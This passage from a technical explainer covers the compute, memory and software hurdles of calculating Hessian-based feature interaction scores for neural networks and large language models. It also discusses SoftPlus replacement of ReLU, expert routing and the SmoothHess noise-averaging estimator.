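$$\nabla f = \sigma'(w\cdot x)\,w, \qquad Hv = \sigma''(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot v)\,w$$

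With n inputs, the Hessian has n² entries, but computing its product with v takes only one sum over the inputs, w·v, and a rescaling of w. A deep network repeats this kind of calculation at every layer, so the time and memory for the product grow in proportion to those for the gradient. Pearlmutter took derivatives with respect to weights, but the calculation works the same way for inputs.

Nobody has to derive these steps by hand any more. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a program's operations, does it in libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. It has a forward mode, which carries the derivative along one direction through the network together with the values, and a reverse mode (backpropagation), which stores the intermediate values and then works backwards from the output to get the whole gradient. A Hessian-vector product can combine them in three ways:

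- Forward-over-reverse computes the gradient by backpropagation and differentiates that calculation along v in forward mode.
- Reverse-over-forward first computes the slope of f along v and then backpropagates through it.
- Reverse-over-reverse computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v and backpropagates again.

All three give the same vector.

### The cost of one product

Most of the work in a transformer is multiplication by weight matrices. A gradient with respect to the input uses each matrix twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. A Hessian-vector product needs two more multiplications per matrix for the derivatives along v, which doubles the work, so c should be about 2. *Rod Flow* (2026) gives the same figure for forward-over-reverse in PyTorch, while *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) assumes a more cautious 5.

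Measured values cover about the same range. A 2024 benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, timed Hessian-vector products for an image network and two transformers (ViT and BERT) on an A100 GPU. In JAX with compilation, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, possibly because the compiler did not yet support the functions involved. The benchmark took derivatives with respect to weights, and its BERT inputs had only 32 tokens, so the ratios may differ for input derivatives on long prompts.

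The gradient at a path point does not depend on $\delta_i$, so it is the same for every token. A program can compute it once, keep the record of the calculation (the computation graph) in memory and reuse it for all 1,000 products. In the JAX measurements, the extra time beyond the gradient was one to two gradients, so reuse could reduce c to between 1 and 2. PyTorch frees the graph after each product by default, so reuse requires setting it to retain the graph.

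### A worked budget

For Llama-3.1-8B and a 1,000-token prompt, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, and a gradient with respect to the input takes twice that. An A100 running at 40% of its peak of 312 trillion operations per second computes one gradient in about 0.26 seconds. The table also assumes 50 path points, one baseline and c between 2 and 4, without reusing the gradient.

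| Scores | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients for all tokens | 50 gradients | 13 seconds |
| Pair scores of one token with all others | 50 products | 26 to 52 seconds |
| Pair scores of all tokens | 50,000 products | 7 to 14 hours |
| Pair scores of all embedding coordinates | 205 million products | 3 to 7 years |

Attribution takes little compute because one backward pass gives the slopes for every feature. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, list this as the main advantage of gradient methods on language models, since replacing internal activations one at a time takes a separate forward pass for each. Their version of Integrated Gradients, which they ran on models up to Llama-3.1-8B, needs one gradient per path point, regardless of how many components it scores. Pair scores lose most of this advantage because each token needs its own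 product. For 1,000 tokens, pair scores take 2,000 to 4,000 times as long to compute as the attributions.

The total time also grows at least with the square of the prompt length. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the number of products and at least doubles the time each product takes, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens would take 28 to 58 hours. Using ten baselines, each with a full path, would multiply the time by ten.

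The number of features is often the easiest factor to change. If the question is how sentences interact, each sentence can be one feature whose vector contains the changes of all its tokens. A prompt with 40 sentences then needs 2,000 products, or 17 to 35 minutes. Computing only the rows for a few tokens of interest also makes sense. Timing ten products on the longest prompt gives a better estimate of cτ than any published ratio.

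### Memory for the second differentiation

Model weights take up a fixed amount of memory, 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. All the derivatives are with respect to the input, so the weights' gradients don't need to be stored, and the code should disable gradient tracking for the weights.

Most of the remaining memory holds activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its output. Backpropagation has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. Reverse-over-reverse also keeps the intermediate values of the gradient calculation, because the second backward pass runs through that calculation too. Forward-over-reverse avoids this in theory, but it carries a derivative alongside every value.

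In practice, memory depends heavily on the software. In the benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a Hessian-vector product needed two to three times the memory of a gradient. With JAX's compiler, the three orders of differentiation used the same amount. Without it, reverse-over-reverse used the most, as theory predicts. In PyTorch, forward-over-reverse used nearly as much as reverse-over-reverse.

*Sound Matching an Analogue Levelling Amplifier Using the Newton-Raphson Method* (2025) compared five ways of computing the same full Hessian for a small audio model in PyTorch. The library's older reverse-over-reverse code took 26.5 milliseconds and 1,066 MB, while reverse-over-forward in the newer code took 64.7 milliseconds and 6,306 MB. Forward-over-reverse needed 3,534 MB, more than either version of reverse-over-reverse. Differences this large make it worth testing more than one order of forward and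 reverse modes on the actual model before choosing.

For a rough estimate, one can measure the peak memory of a single gradient, subtract the weights, multiply the remainder by three and add the weights back. Computing products for several tokens at once multiplies the activation part again. In *A Simple and Efficient Tensor Calculus for Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of JAX ran out of memory on most of the Hessians, apparently because it processed many vectors in one batch. A batch of one is the safest setting for a large model, and it loses little speed on long prompts because a single product already keeps the GPU busy.

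### Software that differentiates only once

A model that trains without trouble can still fail when second derivatives are computed, because training needs only first derivatives. The usual cause is fused attention. A standard attention layer computes a table with one weight for every pair of tokens, which a fused kernel (a single GPU program for the whole layer) avoids storing. Fused kernels have hand-written gradient code, and if nobody has written a derivative of that code, differentiating a second time stops with an error.

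Two threads on PyTorch's forum describe this failure. In *RuntimeError*, a user tried to compute a Hessian-vector product for a GPT model and learned that the backward pass of flash attention, a fused kernel, has no implemented derivative. Calling PyTorch's general attention function did not help, because that function can select the same kernel. In *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a user got the same error from the memory-efficient kernel in PyTorch 2.1.0, with code that had worked in version 1.13.0. Since an update can break working code, it is sensible to record the library version and test one Hessian-vector product on a prompt of a few tokens before a long run.

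Selecting the plain implementation of attention, which PyTorch calls the math backend, solves this problem. It consists of matrix multiplications and a softmax, which PyTorch can differentiate as many times as needed. However, it has to store the attention tables in memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so at two bytes per entry one set of tables takes 2 GB for 1,000 tokens and 131 GB for 8,000. Double differentiation holds several such sets, so memory can be a tighter limit than time on long prompts.

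Activation checkpointing reduces memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. It does not change the derivatives, but in PyTorch only the newer non-reentrant version works with the gradient function that Hessian-vector products normally use; the older "reentrant" version does not. Recomputation takes extra time, so c has to be measured with checkpointing switched on.

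Quantised weights, which libraries store in 4 or 8 bits to save memory, cause no mathematical difficulty, because the weights are constants here and a layer that multiplies its input by a constant matrix has a well-defined derivative however coarse the matrix is. But some libraries use custom kernels that lack a second derivative, as with attention. Methods that also round the activations are worse, because rounding is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, and libraries replace that slope with an artificial one for training.

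Models that do not fit on one GPU raise another problem. According to *Why HVP, not full H*, a documentation page for a Hessian library, PyTorch's standard method for splitting a model across devices (Fully Sharded Data Parallel) breaks double differentiation, because it leaves the communication between devices out of the record that PyTorch needs. The page recommends going back to a difference of two gradients, in a symmetric form:

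$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla f(x+\varepsilon v)-\nabla f(x-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

This works with any software that can compute a gradient, including software that uses fused attention, and it needs no more memory than computing one gradient. Each product takes two gradients, so c is 2. The run on 1,000 tokens and 50 path points therefore needs 100,000 gradients. The one-sided formula, which reuses the gradient at the path point, needs only 50,050 but is less accurate.

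The main difficulty is rounding error, which Pearlmutter warned about. If the derivatives are of ordinary size, the best step ε for the symmetric formula is about the cube root of the relative rounding error, and the resulting error is about the square of that step. With 32-bit numbers, the step is about 0.004 and the error about 0.000015. With bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which most language models run, the step is about 0.16 and the error at least 2%. Rounding in dozens of layers adds to this, and an interaction that is small compared with the gradient can disappear. The fallback therefore usually requires running the model in 32-bit precision, which doubles the memory for weights to 32 GB and makes every gradient slower to compute.

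### The 2021 timing study

Janizek and colleagues concluded that Integrated Hessians scales better with the number of features than many other interaction methods. They timed it on networks with five layers of 128 SoftPlus units and 5, 50 or 500 input features, computing all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs. They also estimated the Shapley interaction index, a masking score that averages over subsets of the other features, from 200 random samples. With 500 features, the Shapley computation did not finish, and they estimated that the full run would take 1,000 hours, or about an hour per input. As the number of features grew, Integrated Hessians also became faster than several simpler methods that need a separate forward pass for each pair.

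The Integrated Hessians paper attributes its runtime result to parallel computation. By the paper's count, the method needs on the order of K × d² passes, more than the d² of a method like ArchDetect. But a GPU can compute many parts of a Hessian at once, while separate forward passes were harder to run in parallel.

That advantage depends on the network being tiny. With 500 inputs, their network has about 130,000 weights, and its Hessian has 250,000 entries, or 1 MB. A GPU can process all 500 unit vectors together, so computing 500 rows need not take much longer than computing one. Llama-3.1-8B has about 60,000 times as many parameters and applies nearly all of them to each of 1,000 tokens, so a single pass takes roughly 60 million times as many operations. One Hessian-vector product already uses the GPU's full capacity, so a thousand take about a thousand times as long.

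The study's features were also smaller. Each was one number, whereas a token is thousands, so code that computes the full Hessian with a library call will fail on a language model long before the input reaches 500 tokens. The row-by-row method solves this and reduces the count from K × d² to K × d, but it still leaves the GPU without spare capacity. The study is good evidence for tabular models with a few hundred columns, but it does not show that Integrated Hessians is faster than masking on a language model, where forward passes take less compute than second derivatives and use the GPU just as fully.

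### Published times for language models

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports times for second derivatives on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. At 1,024 tokens, 1,000 examples took 310 seconds on Qwen2.5-3B, 455 seconds on GPT-J-6B and 520 seconds on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, using a single 80 GB A100.

These times are too short for the method as the paper describes it, which computes at least one Hessian-vector product per token. At 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, each example takes less than half a second. Even at its theoretical peak speed, an A100 could complete at most about six products on a 6-billion-parameter model in that time, when the method needs at least 1,024. The paper also gives the same 455 seconds for prompts of 512 tokens. It reports a result for Llama-3.1-70B too, but that model's weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits and would not fit on the card.

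The figures, including the 1,230 seconds for 2,048 tokens mentioned in the introduction, are therefore not reliable enough to budget from. Even correct times would cover only part of the work for pair scores. The method differentiates only at the real input, not along a path, and keeps only the part of each product that belongs to the token itself. Pair scores can use the whole product, but they need a new one for every token at every path point.

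## Replacing activations that have no useful second derivative

The time and memory estimates assume that each Hessian-vector product gives information about feature interactions. On a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the code takes the full time but returns a vector of zeros, without raising an error.

### Where the curvature of a ReLU network is

In the backward pass, a ReLU multiplies the incoming gradient by 1 if the neuron's input was positive and by 0 otherwise. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, this gives

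$$\nabla f = W^{\mathsf T}(m \odot v)$$

where m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are on, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Differentiating again requires the derivative of m. But m is constant except where a neuron switches on or off, so its derivative is zero. Libraries return zero at the switching point too, so adding path points does not help.

The features still interact, because whether $x_1$ can affect a neuron's output depends on the other features that feed into the neuron. This dependence comes entirely from the kinks, where the slopes jump.

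Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, had to work around ReLU's zero second derivative for a different reason. They wanted to alter an image imperceptibly so that its gradient map would show a picture of their choice. This optimisation needs the derivative of the gradient, so they replaced ReLU with SoftPlus while optimising, then tested the altered images on the original ReLU network.

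A matrix of zeros is easy to notice, but the problem can also hide behind other curvature. As Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, point out, the softmax that turns logits into probabilities has second derivatives of its own. In a two-class model with probability p = σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function and the logit z comes from a ReLU network, automatic differentiation returns

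$$\nabla^2 p = \sigma''(z)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^{\mathsf T}$$

The interaction score for each pair of features is then the product of their two slopes times a common factor. The matrix looks plausible but contains none of the interactions inside the network. A transformer with ReLU layers is misleading in the same way, because attention and normalisation supply some curvature. The safest way to check for such layers is to read the model's layer list.

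### One neuron worked by hand

For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output is 1 when both features are on and 0 at the other three corners, so the four-point difference is 1. Along the path, the ReLU's argument is 2t − 1, so the slope in each feature is 0 before t = 1/2 and 1 after it.

With ordinary differentiation, the pair score is 0 and each self term has only its first-derivative part:

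$$\int_{1/2}^1 (-\ln t)\,dt = \frac{1-\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.153$$

The scores add up to 0.307, although the output changes by 1.

To count the kink, treat the second derivative as a spike. The slope rises by 1 as the neuron's input passes zero, so the spike has an area of 1 when measured against that input. The input moves 2 units for each unit of t, which makes the area 1/2 when measured along the path. The weight t(−ln t) is (ln 2)/2 at the kink, so the pair score is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. The second-derivative part of each self term is the same amount:

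$$\Gamma \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.327 & 0.173 \\ 0.173 & 0.327 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row now adds up to 1/2 and the whole matrix to 1.

The same calculation works for any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, provided the path crosses its kinks one at a time. At the kink at $t_k$, let $a_i^k$ be feature i's total change multiplied by the jump in its slope. Then, for two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \sum_k t_k(-\ln t_k)\,\frac{a_i^k a_j^k}{\sum_l a_l^k}$$

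The formula is exact and needs only the gradients on either side of each kink. But the code has to find every kink separately, and in a large network a single path can cross many thousands, so the formula is mainly useful for testing code on small networks.

The difference of two gradients, the fallback from the previous section, also detects a kink if the two gradients are taken on opposite sides of it. With the step of 0.004 suggested for 32-bit numbers, this happens along only 0.4% of the path in the example, so fifty evenly spaced points will usually miss the kink.

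### The SoftPlus replacement

Janizek and colleagues solve the problem by replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_b(z) = \frac1b\log(1+e^{bz})$$

SoftPlus has slope σ(bz), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is a bell-shaped curve with an area of 1, a height of b/4 and a width at half height of about 3.5/b. SoftPlus therefore spreads out the spike in ReLU's second derivative so that ordinary differentiation can measure it. As the sharpness b increases, the bell narrows and SoftPlus gets closer to ReLU.

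The code replaces the activation after training, keeps all the weights and computes the scores on the resulting network, so no retraining is necessary. In PyTorch, swapping the ReLU layers misses any ReLU that the model calls as a function. Leaky ReLU and max-pooling also have kinks and need their own smooth versions.

For the single neuron, numerical integration gives these scores:

| Sharpness b | Pair score | Each self term | Sum of all four entries |
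|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the kink counted | 0.173 | 0.327 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.327 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.331 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.344 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.396 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.441 | 1 |

At b = 10, the pair score is about 2% too low. At b = 1, about two thirds of it has moved into the self terms, because SoftPlus with a small b is nearly linear over the range of inputs the neuron receives, and a linear function has no interactions between its inputs.

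The scores sum to exactly 1 for every b, because SoftPlus(z) − SoftPlus(−z) = z and the neuron's input is −1 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Checking completeness cannot detect oversmoothing, because the scores always add up to the output change of the smoothed network, however far that network is from the original. Comparing the sum with the original network's output change can detect a difference, but not here. At b = 1, the smoothed output is 0.313 too high at both ends of the path, so the errors cancel.

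Comparing the SoftPlus network's row totals with those of the original ReLU network does work as a check. As the second section showed, first derivatives alone give $R_i$, the total of the second-derivative terms in row i. It equals the change in feature i times the integral of its slope weighted by 1 + ln t. The formula also holds for the ReLU network with its kinks counted, because the jumps in slope are part of the gradient. In the example, $R_1$ is (ln 2)/2, or 0.347, for the ReLU network. The SoftPlus network's total is 0.338 at b = 10 but only 0.119 at b = 1. One gradient per path point gives the target totals for all features. The check constrains only the row totals, so it can miss errors in individual pairs that cancel.

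The Integrated Hessians paper prints the exponent in its replacement function with the wrong sign, as $e^{-bz}$. The error appears in the main text, in the appendix that derives the scores, and in the 2020 preprint. The printed function is the mirror image of the correct one, so it approximates max(0, −z). For a single neuron its second derivative is the same, so the pair score in the example would still be 0.169 at b = 10, but the scores would add up to −1. In a deep network the outputs would be unrelated to the original ones, so comparing them reveals the mistake immediately.

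### What Dombrowski and colleagues proved

Janizek and colleagues overstate an earlier result when they justify replacing ReLU with SoftPlus. They write that Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) proved that the replacement barely changes a trained network's outputs and attributions. Neither of the two theorems in that paper shows that a deep SoftPlus network stays close to the ReLU network it replaces.

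Dombrowski and colleagues' first theorem limits how quickly the gradient's direction can change. They show that the overall size of a SoftPlus network's Hessian is at most b times a constant that depends on the weights. The gradient directions at two inputs with the same output can therefore differ by at most b times another constant times the distance between the inputs, measured along the surface of equal output. The theorem limits curvature but does not show that any particular second derivative is correct, and the ReLU network has no ordinary second derivative to compare it with.

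The second theorem applies to a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$. Adding random noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution to the input and averaging the gradient gives exactly the gradient of a SoftPlus neuron. For deeper networks, the paper reports only that averaging over noise and replacing ReLU with SoftPlus produce similar-looking gradient maps.

Experiments on image classifiers support the claim that the gradients are close, since the gradient maps of the SoftPlus version approached those of the original as b grew. For most networks, b rose from 10 to 100 during the optimisation. For DenseNet-121, an image classifier with 121 layers, it had to rise from 30 to 300, because at smaller values the SoftPlus map did not resemble the ReLU map.

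The same paper recommends a b of about 1 for a different purpose, making gradient maps harder to manipulate. That works because a small b changes the map. It is a poor starting point for computing interactions, where the aim is to describe the original network.

For one neuron, SoftPlus is never more than (ln 2)/b above ReLU, so the outputs converge as b grows. The slopes also converge except at the kink, where they differ by 1/2 for every b. The second derivatives grow without limit at the kink and shrink to zero elsewhere, so only their integrals converge, as the pair scores in the table do. In a deep network, errors also pass through later layers, so a bound for one neuron does not guarantee much about the final output.

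Torop and colleagues found more direct evidence that the Hessian of a SoftPlus network contains information about the original ReLU network. They used the SoftPlus network's gradient and Hessian to build a quadratic approximation around each input, then measured how well it predicted the ReLU network's logit nearby. At the smallest radius, adding the Hessian reduced the mean squared error from 4.6 to 1.2 millionths on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 0.013 to 0.0021 on the photographs of CIFAR10. They chose the best of more than 100 values of b on separate data.

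Janizek and colleagues ran the ranking test in the second section on ReLU networks, so it is also evidence for the replacement. Their method still ranked the interactions well, but those networks had only three layers of 64 neurons.

### One value of b smooths neurons unevenly

How much SoftPlus changes a neuron depends on the size of the neuron's inputs. With b = 10 the bend is about 0.35 wide, which is narrow for a neuron whose inputs range from −20 to 20 and very wide for one whose inputs range from −0.2 to 0.2.

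ReLU(z) and 0.1 × ReLU(10z) are the same function, but replacing ReLU with SoftPlus at b = 1 gives the first a sharpness of 1 and the second an effective sharpness of 10. In the worked example, the first would give a pair score of 0.059 and the second 0.169. Two networks with identical outputs for every input can therefore get different interaction scores, and the ranking of pairs within one network can depend on how training scaled the weights.

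Janizek and colleagues list implementation invariance, meaning that equal functions get equal scores, among the properties of Integrated Hessians. The formula has this property, but it no longer holds after the SoftPlus replacement, except in the limit of large b. Setting b for each neuron in inverse proportion to the spread of its inputs would remove the dependence on scaling.

Torop and colleagues show in a toy case that SoftPlus can smooth unevenly. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce $Kx_1x_2$, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of the plane. At the origin, the equally weighted average of the mixed derivative is 2.5. They computed the SoftPlus Hessian there for values of b from 0.1 to 10,000, and it reached 2.5 only between about b = 100 and b = 3,000. The target of 2.5 is partly a choice, since nothing requires weighting the quadrants equally. But SoftPlus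 doesn't let the analyst choose the weights at all, which is why their own method, SmoothHess, smooths the network's output instead of its neurons.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that SoftPlus networks with a smaller b had smaller Hessians, while the size of their weights stayed about the same. The size of a second derivative therefore depends partly on b, so interaction scores computed with different values of b are not directly comparable.

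### Which transformers need a replacement

Most language models do not need a replacement activation. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by σ(z). Both are smooth, as are attention's softmax and the matrix multiplications. Janizek and colleagues made no replacement in DistilBERT because it uses GELU. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the worked budget, needs none either because it uses SiLU.

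GELU and SiLU bend gently. Their second derivatives at zero are 0.80 and 0.50, the same as those of SoftPlus with b of about 3.2 and 2, respectively. This smoothness introduces no bias, because the model was trained with these activations and they are part of the function to be explained.

A smooth component can still bend sharply. RMSNorm, the normalisation layer in many language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, with a small constant ε under the root to prevent division by zero. On a path that starts from an all-zero embedding, the normalised vector reaches nearly its full length almost at once. With ε = 0.00001 and an embedding whose root mean square is 1, it reaches 95% of full length at t = 0.0095, within the first 1% of the path. A baseline with an ordinary length, such as a mask embedding, avoids this.

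ReLU itself is still common in image models, including the ResNet and VGG families. Among recent open language models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family uses a variant, squared ReLU, which is max(0, z)². *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes it in the expert layers of a model with 31.6 billion parameters, and *Training nGPT* (2026) names it as the activation of the Nemotron 3 architecture. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which traces the function to an earlier paper called Primer, found that it slightly improves standard layers but makes gated ones worse. (A gated layer multiplies two transformed copies of its input together, and usually applies SiLU to one of them.)

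Squared ReLU does not need replacing. Its slope, 2 max(0, z), has no jump, and its second derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 2 for positive ones. There is no spike for automatic differentiation to miss. For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)^2$ on the same path as before, ordinary differentiation gives

$$\Gamma_{12} = \int_{1/2}^1 2t(-\ln t)\,dt \approx 0.202$$

and self terms of 0.298 each, which add up to the full output change of 1. Using SoftPlus here would only add a bias.

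### Expert routing, token selection and rounding

The Nemotron 3 models raise a different problem because they are mixture-of-experts models, which run only the highest-scoring experts for each token. The model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses 6 of 128 experts, and the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses 22 of 512.

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, analyse this selection as a division of a layer's input space into regions, each with a fixed set of experts. Within a region the layer is smooth if its experts are, and at a boundary the output jumps. The boundaries take up no volume, so a randomly chosen point almost never lies on one. But they also prove that an input moving at random will eventually hit a boundary, almost always one where just two experts are tied. A path from a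 baseline to a real input isn't random, but it is long, and a model with 40 expert layers and 1,000 tokens makes 40,000 selections at every point on it. Some of these selections are bound to change along the way.

Automatic differentiation does not capture these changes. *ProbMoE* (2026) explains that the selection is constant except at boundaries, so gradients reach the router only through the weights of the selected experts. The formulas in *Router Drift Control* (2026) likewise give a derivative of exactly zero for the score of any unselected expert. The second derivatives are correct for the running experts but omit the effect of switching to others.

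Unlike ReLU kinks, routing switches cause errors in the attributions as well as the interactions. Smoothing them is also harder, because the second derivative of a smoothed jump has a positive and a negative peak, and both grow with the square of the sharpness.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the expert selection at its value for the real input, which reduced the completeness gap in Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE. The interaction scores then describe a model with fixed routing, and they leave out any interaction in which one word changes which experts process another. Tran Huu and colleagues offer an alternative for existing models that gradually brings in additional experts whose scores are close to the selection threshold, which makes the output continuous. The output may still have kinks, and the model being explained differs slightly from the original.

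*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open model whose early layers choose experts by applying a fixed rule to the token ID. These choices stay the same as the embedding moves along the path, as long as the code keeps passing the original token IDs.

DeepSeek's models also select which earlier tokens to attend to. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called the lightning indexer scores earlier tokens using ReLU, and attention uses only those with the highest scores. Replacing this ReLU would not recover any interactions, because the scores affect the output only by determining which tokens attention can use. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the indexer selects 2,048 tokens, so on a shorter prompt attention includes every earlier token and the selection never changes.

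Rounding the activations produces many small jumps. If the artificial slope that libraries use for rounding is 1, differentiating twice gives roughly the curvature of the unrounded network. Running a higher-precision version avoids the approximation. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in both 16-bit and 4-bit formats, and the 16-bit version is better here. DeepSeek-V4 stores the weights of its routed experts in 4 bits, and one can convert those weights to a wider format without changing their values.

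| Component | Second derivative from ordinary differentiation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max-pooling | Zero, so all curvature is missing | Smooth version such as SoftPlus |
| Squared ReLU | Correct | None |
| GELU, SiLU, softmax, RMSNorm | Correct | None |
| Selection of experts or tokens | Correct between switches, missing at them | Fixed selection |
| Rounded activations | Zero or artificial | Higher-precision version |

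### Choosing b

The right value of b depends on the size of the inputs to a network's neurons, so no single value suits every network. Sensible values to try are 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. Comparing them requires only a handful of typical inputs and, for each input, the rows of a few features.

1. Compare the outputs of the original and smoothed networks at the real input, at the baseline and at several points between them. The comparison should use the outputs themselves, not just the change from one end to the other. In the worked example at b = 1, the change is perfect, but the output is 1.313 instead of 1 at the input and 0.693 instead of 0 at the midpoint. Errors above about 5% of the total output change are a reason to reject a value.

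2. Compare the predictions on a larger set of inputs. This takes only forward passes, and a b that changes the predicted class on more than a few of them is too small. Agreement is a weak test, since a classifier can keep its prediction while its slopes change a great deal.

3. Compare the row totals $R_i$ of the original network with those of the smoothed one. This is the step that detects interactions that have moved into the self terms.

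4. Compare the interaction rankings at neighbouring values of b, including the signs of the strongest pairs. In the single-neuron example, the pair score nearly triples between b = 1 and b = 10 but changes by only about 2% between 10 and 100. A real network should show a similar levelling off.

The best choice is the smallest b that passes the first three comparisons and gives nearly the same ranking as the next larger values. A larger b brings little benefit and requires more path points, because the peaks in the second derivative become narrower. The number of path points therefore has to rise with b during the comparison. Otherwise the points can miss the peaks at large b and make the ranking unstable, which could be mistaken for an effect of the smoothing.

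If the ranking never stabilizes, one can report only the pairs that keep their sign and approximate rank across the range, and check them with four-point differences on the original network, which need no smoothing. Researchers should report b with any published score, because nobody can otherwise reproduce the score or compare it with others.

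## Smoothing the output with random noise

SoftPlus smooths every neuron separately, so its effect on the final output depends on how training happened to scale the weights. SmoothHess, the method that Torop and colleagues propose instead, leaves the network unchanged and smooths its output. It adds Gaussian noise ξ to the input, averages the output over the noise and takes the Hessian of that average:

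$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\xi)\bigr],\quad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma), \qquad \mathrm{SmoothHess}(x) = \nabla^2 \bar f(x)$$

The covariance matrix Σ sets how far the noise spreads in each direction. In the simplest case, every feature gets independent noise with standard deviation σ. (From here on, σ is this number and not the sigmoid function.)

The averaged output has no kinks, even if the network has many. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same smoothing to extend its theory to ReLU networks. It lists the standard properties: the smoothed network has derivatives of every order, approaches the original as σ shrinks, and has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most order L/σ, where L is the network's steepest slope. The noise moves the input by at most σ√d on average, where d is the number of inputs, so the smoothed and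 original outputs differ by at most Lσ√d. This limit holds for networks of any depth, while the corresponding limit for SoftPlus, (ln 2)/b, covers only one neuron.

### Why averaging Hessians gives zero

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Averaging the Hessian this way fails on a ReLU network. A random point almost never lands exactly on a kink, so every Hessian in the average is a matrix of zeros.

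SmoothHess averages first and differentiates afterwards. The averaged output bends near a kink because, as x moves, more of the noisy inputs fall on one side and fewer on the other. For a single feature, let q be the density of the noise. The slope of the averaged output is

$$\bar f'(x) = \int f'(z)\,q(z-x)\,dz$$

Here x appears only inside q, which is smooth, so the second differentiation does not touch the network. Since the Gaussian density satisfies q′(u) = −(u/σ²) q(u),

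$$\bar f''(x) = \int f'(z)\,\frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,q(z-x)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\xi}{\sigma^2}\,f'(x+\xi)\right]$$

With many features, this becomes

$$\nabla^2\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Sigma^{-1}\xi\;\nabla f(x+\xi)^{\mathsf T}\right]$$

If the noise is independent across features, the entry for features i and j measures how much the output's slope in feature j tends to rise when the noise pushes feature i up.

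The formula is a version of Stein's lemma, which Charles Stein published in 1981. The usual second-order version equates the right-hand side with the average Hessian of f and requires a continuous gradient, which a ReLU network lacks. Torop and colleagues prove that the right-hand side equals the Hessian of the averaged output for any function whose steepness is bounded, including ReLU networks.

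### The estimator

For a chosen input x, covariance Σ and number of draws n:

1. Draw n noise vectors $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ from the Gaussian distribution.
2. Compute the gradient $g_k$ at each noisy input $x+\xi_k$.
3. Multiply the column $\Sigma^{-1}\xi_k$ by the row $g_k^{\mathsf T}$, which gives a matrix with an entry for every pair of features, and average these matrices over all draws.
4. Average the result with its transpose, because a finite sample rarely produces a symmetric matrix.

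The paper's equation is correct, but its pseudocode adds the transpose without dividing by two, which doubles every entry. Averaging the gradients from step 2 also gives SmoothGrad, the gradient of the same smoothed output, with almost no extra computation.

None of these steps differentiates the network twice, so the estimator works with fused attention and other software that supports only first derivatives. A single draw needs no more memory than computing a gradient.

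For a one-dimensional ReLU, the slope is 1 above zero and 0 below it, so the formula can be worked out exactly:

$$\bar f''(x) = \int_{-x}^{\infty}\frac{u}{\sigma^2}\,q(u)\,du = q(x)$$

The smoothed second derivative is the density of the noise at the kink. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.80 when x is at the kink and 0.11 when x is one unit away. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) reaches the same result from a closed form for the smoothed ReLU, whose slope is the cumulative normal distribution. The area under the second derivative is 1, as it is for SoftPlus, so the two methods do nearly the same thing on a single neuron, though they differ in networks with several layers.

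To see the estimator at work, take x = 0 and σ = 1, where the exact answer is 0.399. Four draws of 0.8, −0.5, 1.3 and −1.1 have slopes 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the estimate is (0.8 + 1.3)/4 = 0.525. Torop and colleagues found that using −ξ along with every ξ can speed up convergence. Adding the four mirror images here gives 0.463. A mirrored pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,\Sigma^{-1}\xi\,\bigl[\nabla f(x+\xi)-\nabla f(x-\xi)\bigr]^{\mathsf T}$$

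which is a difference of two gradients, like the fallback for Hessian-vector products, but with a random direction and a much larger step. Any part of the gradient that is the same at both points cancels.

### What the noise level controls

When d is large, a Gaussian noise vector with d independent entries, each with standard deviation σ, nearly always has a length close to σ√d. Setting σ to about r/√d therefore samples the network's behaviour at a distance of about r from the input. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and r = 0.25, σ is about 0.009.

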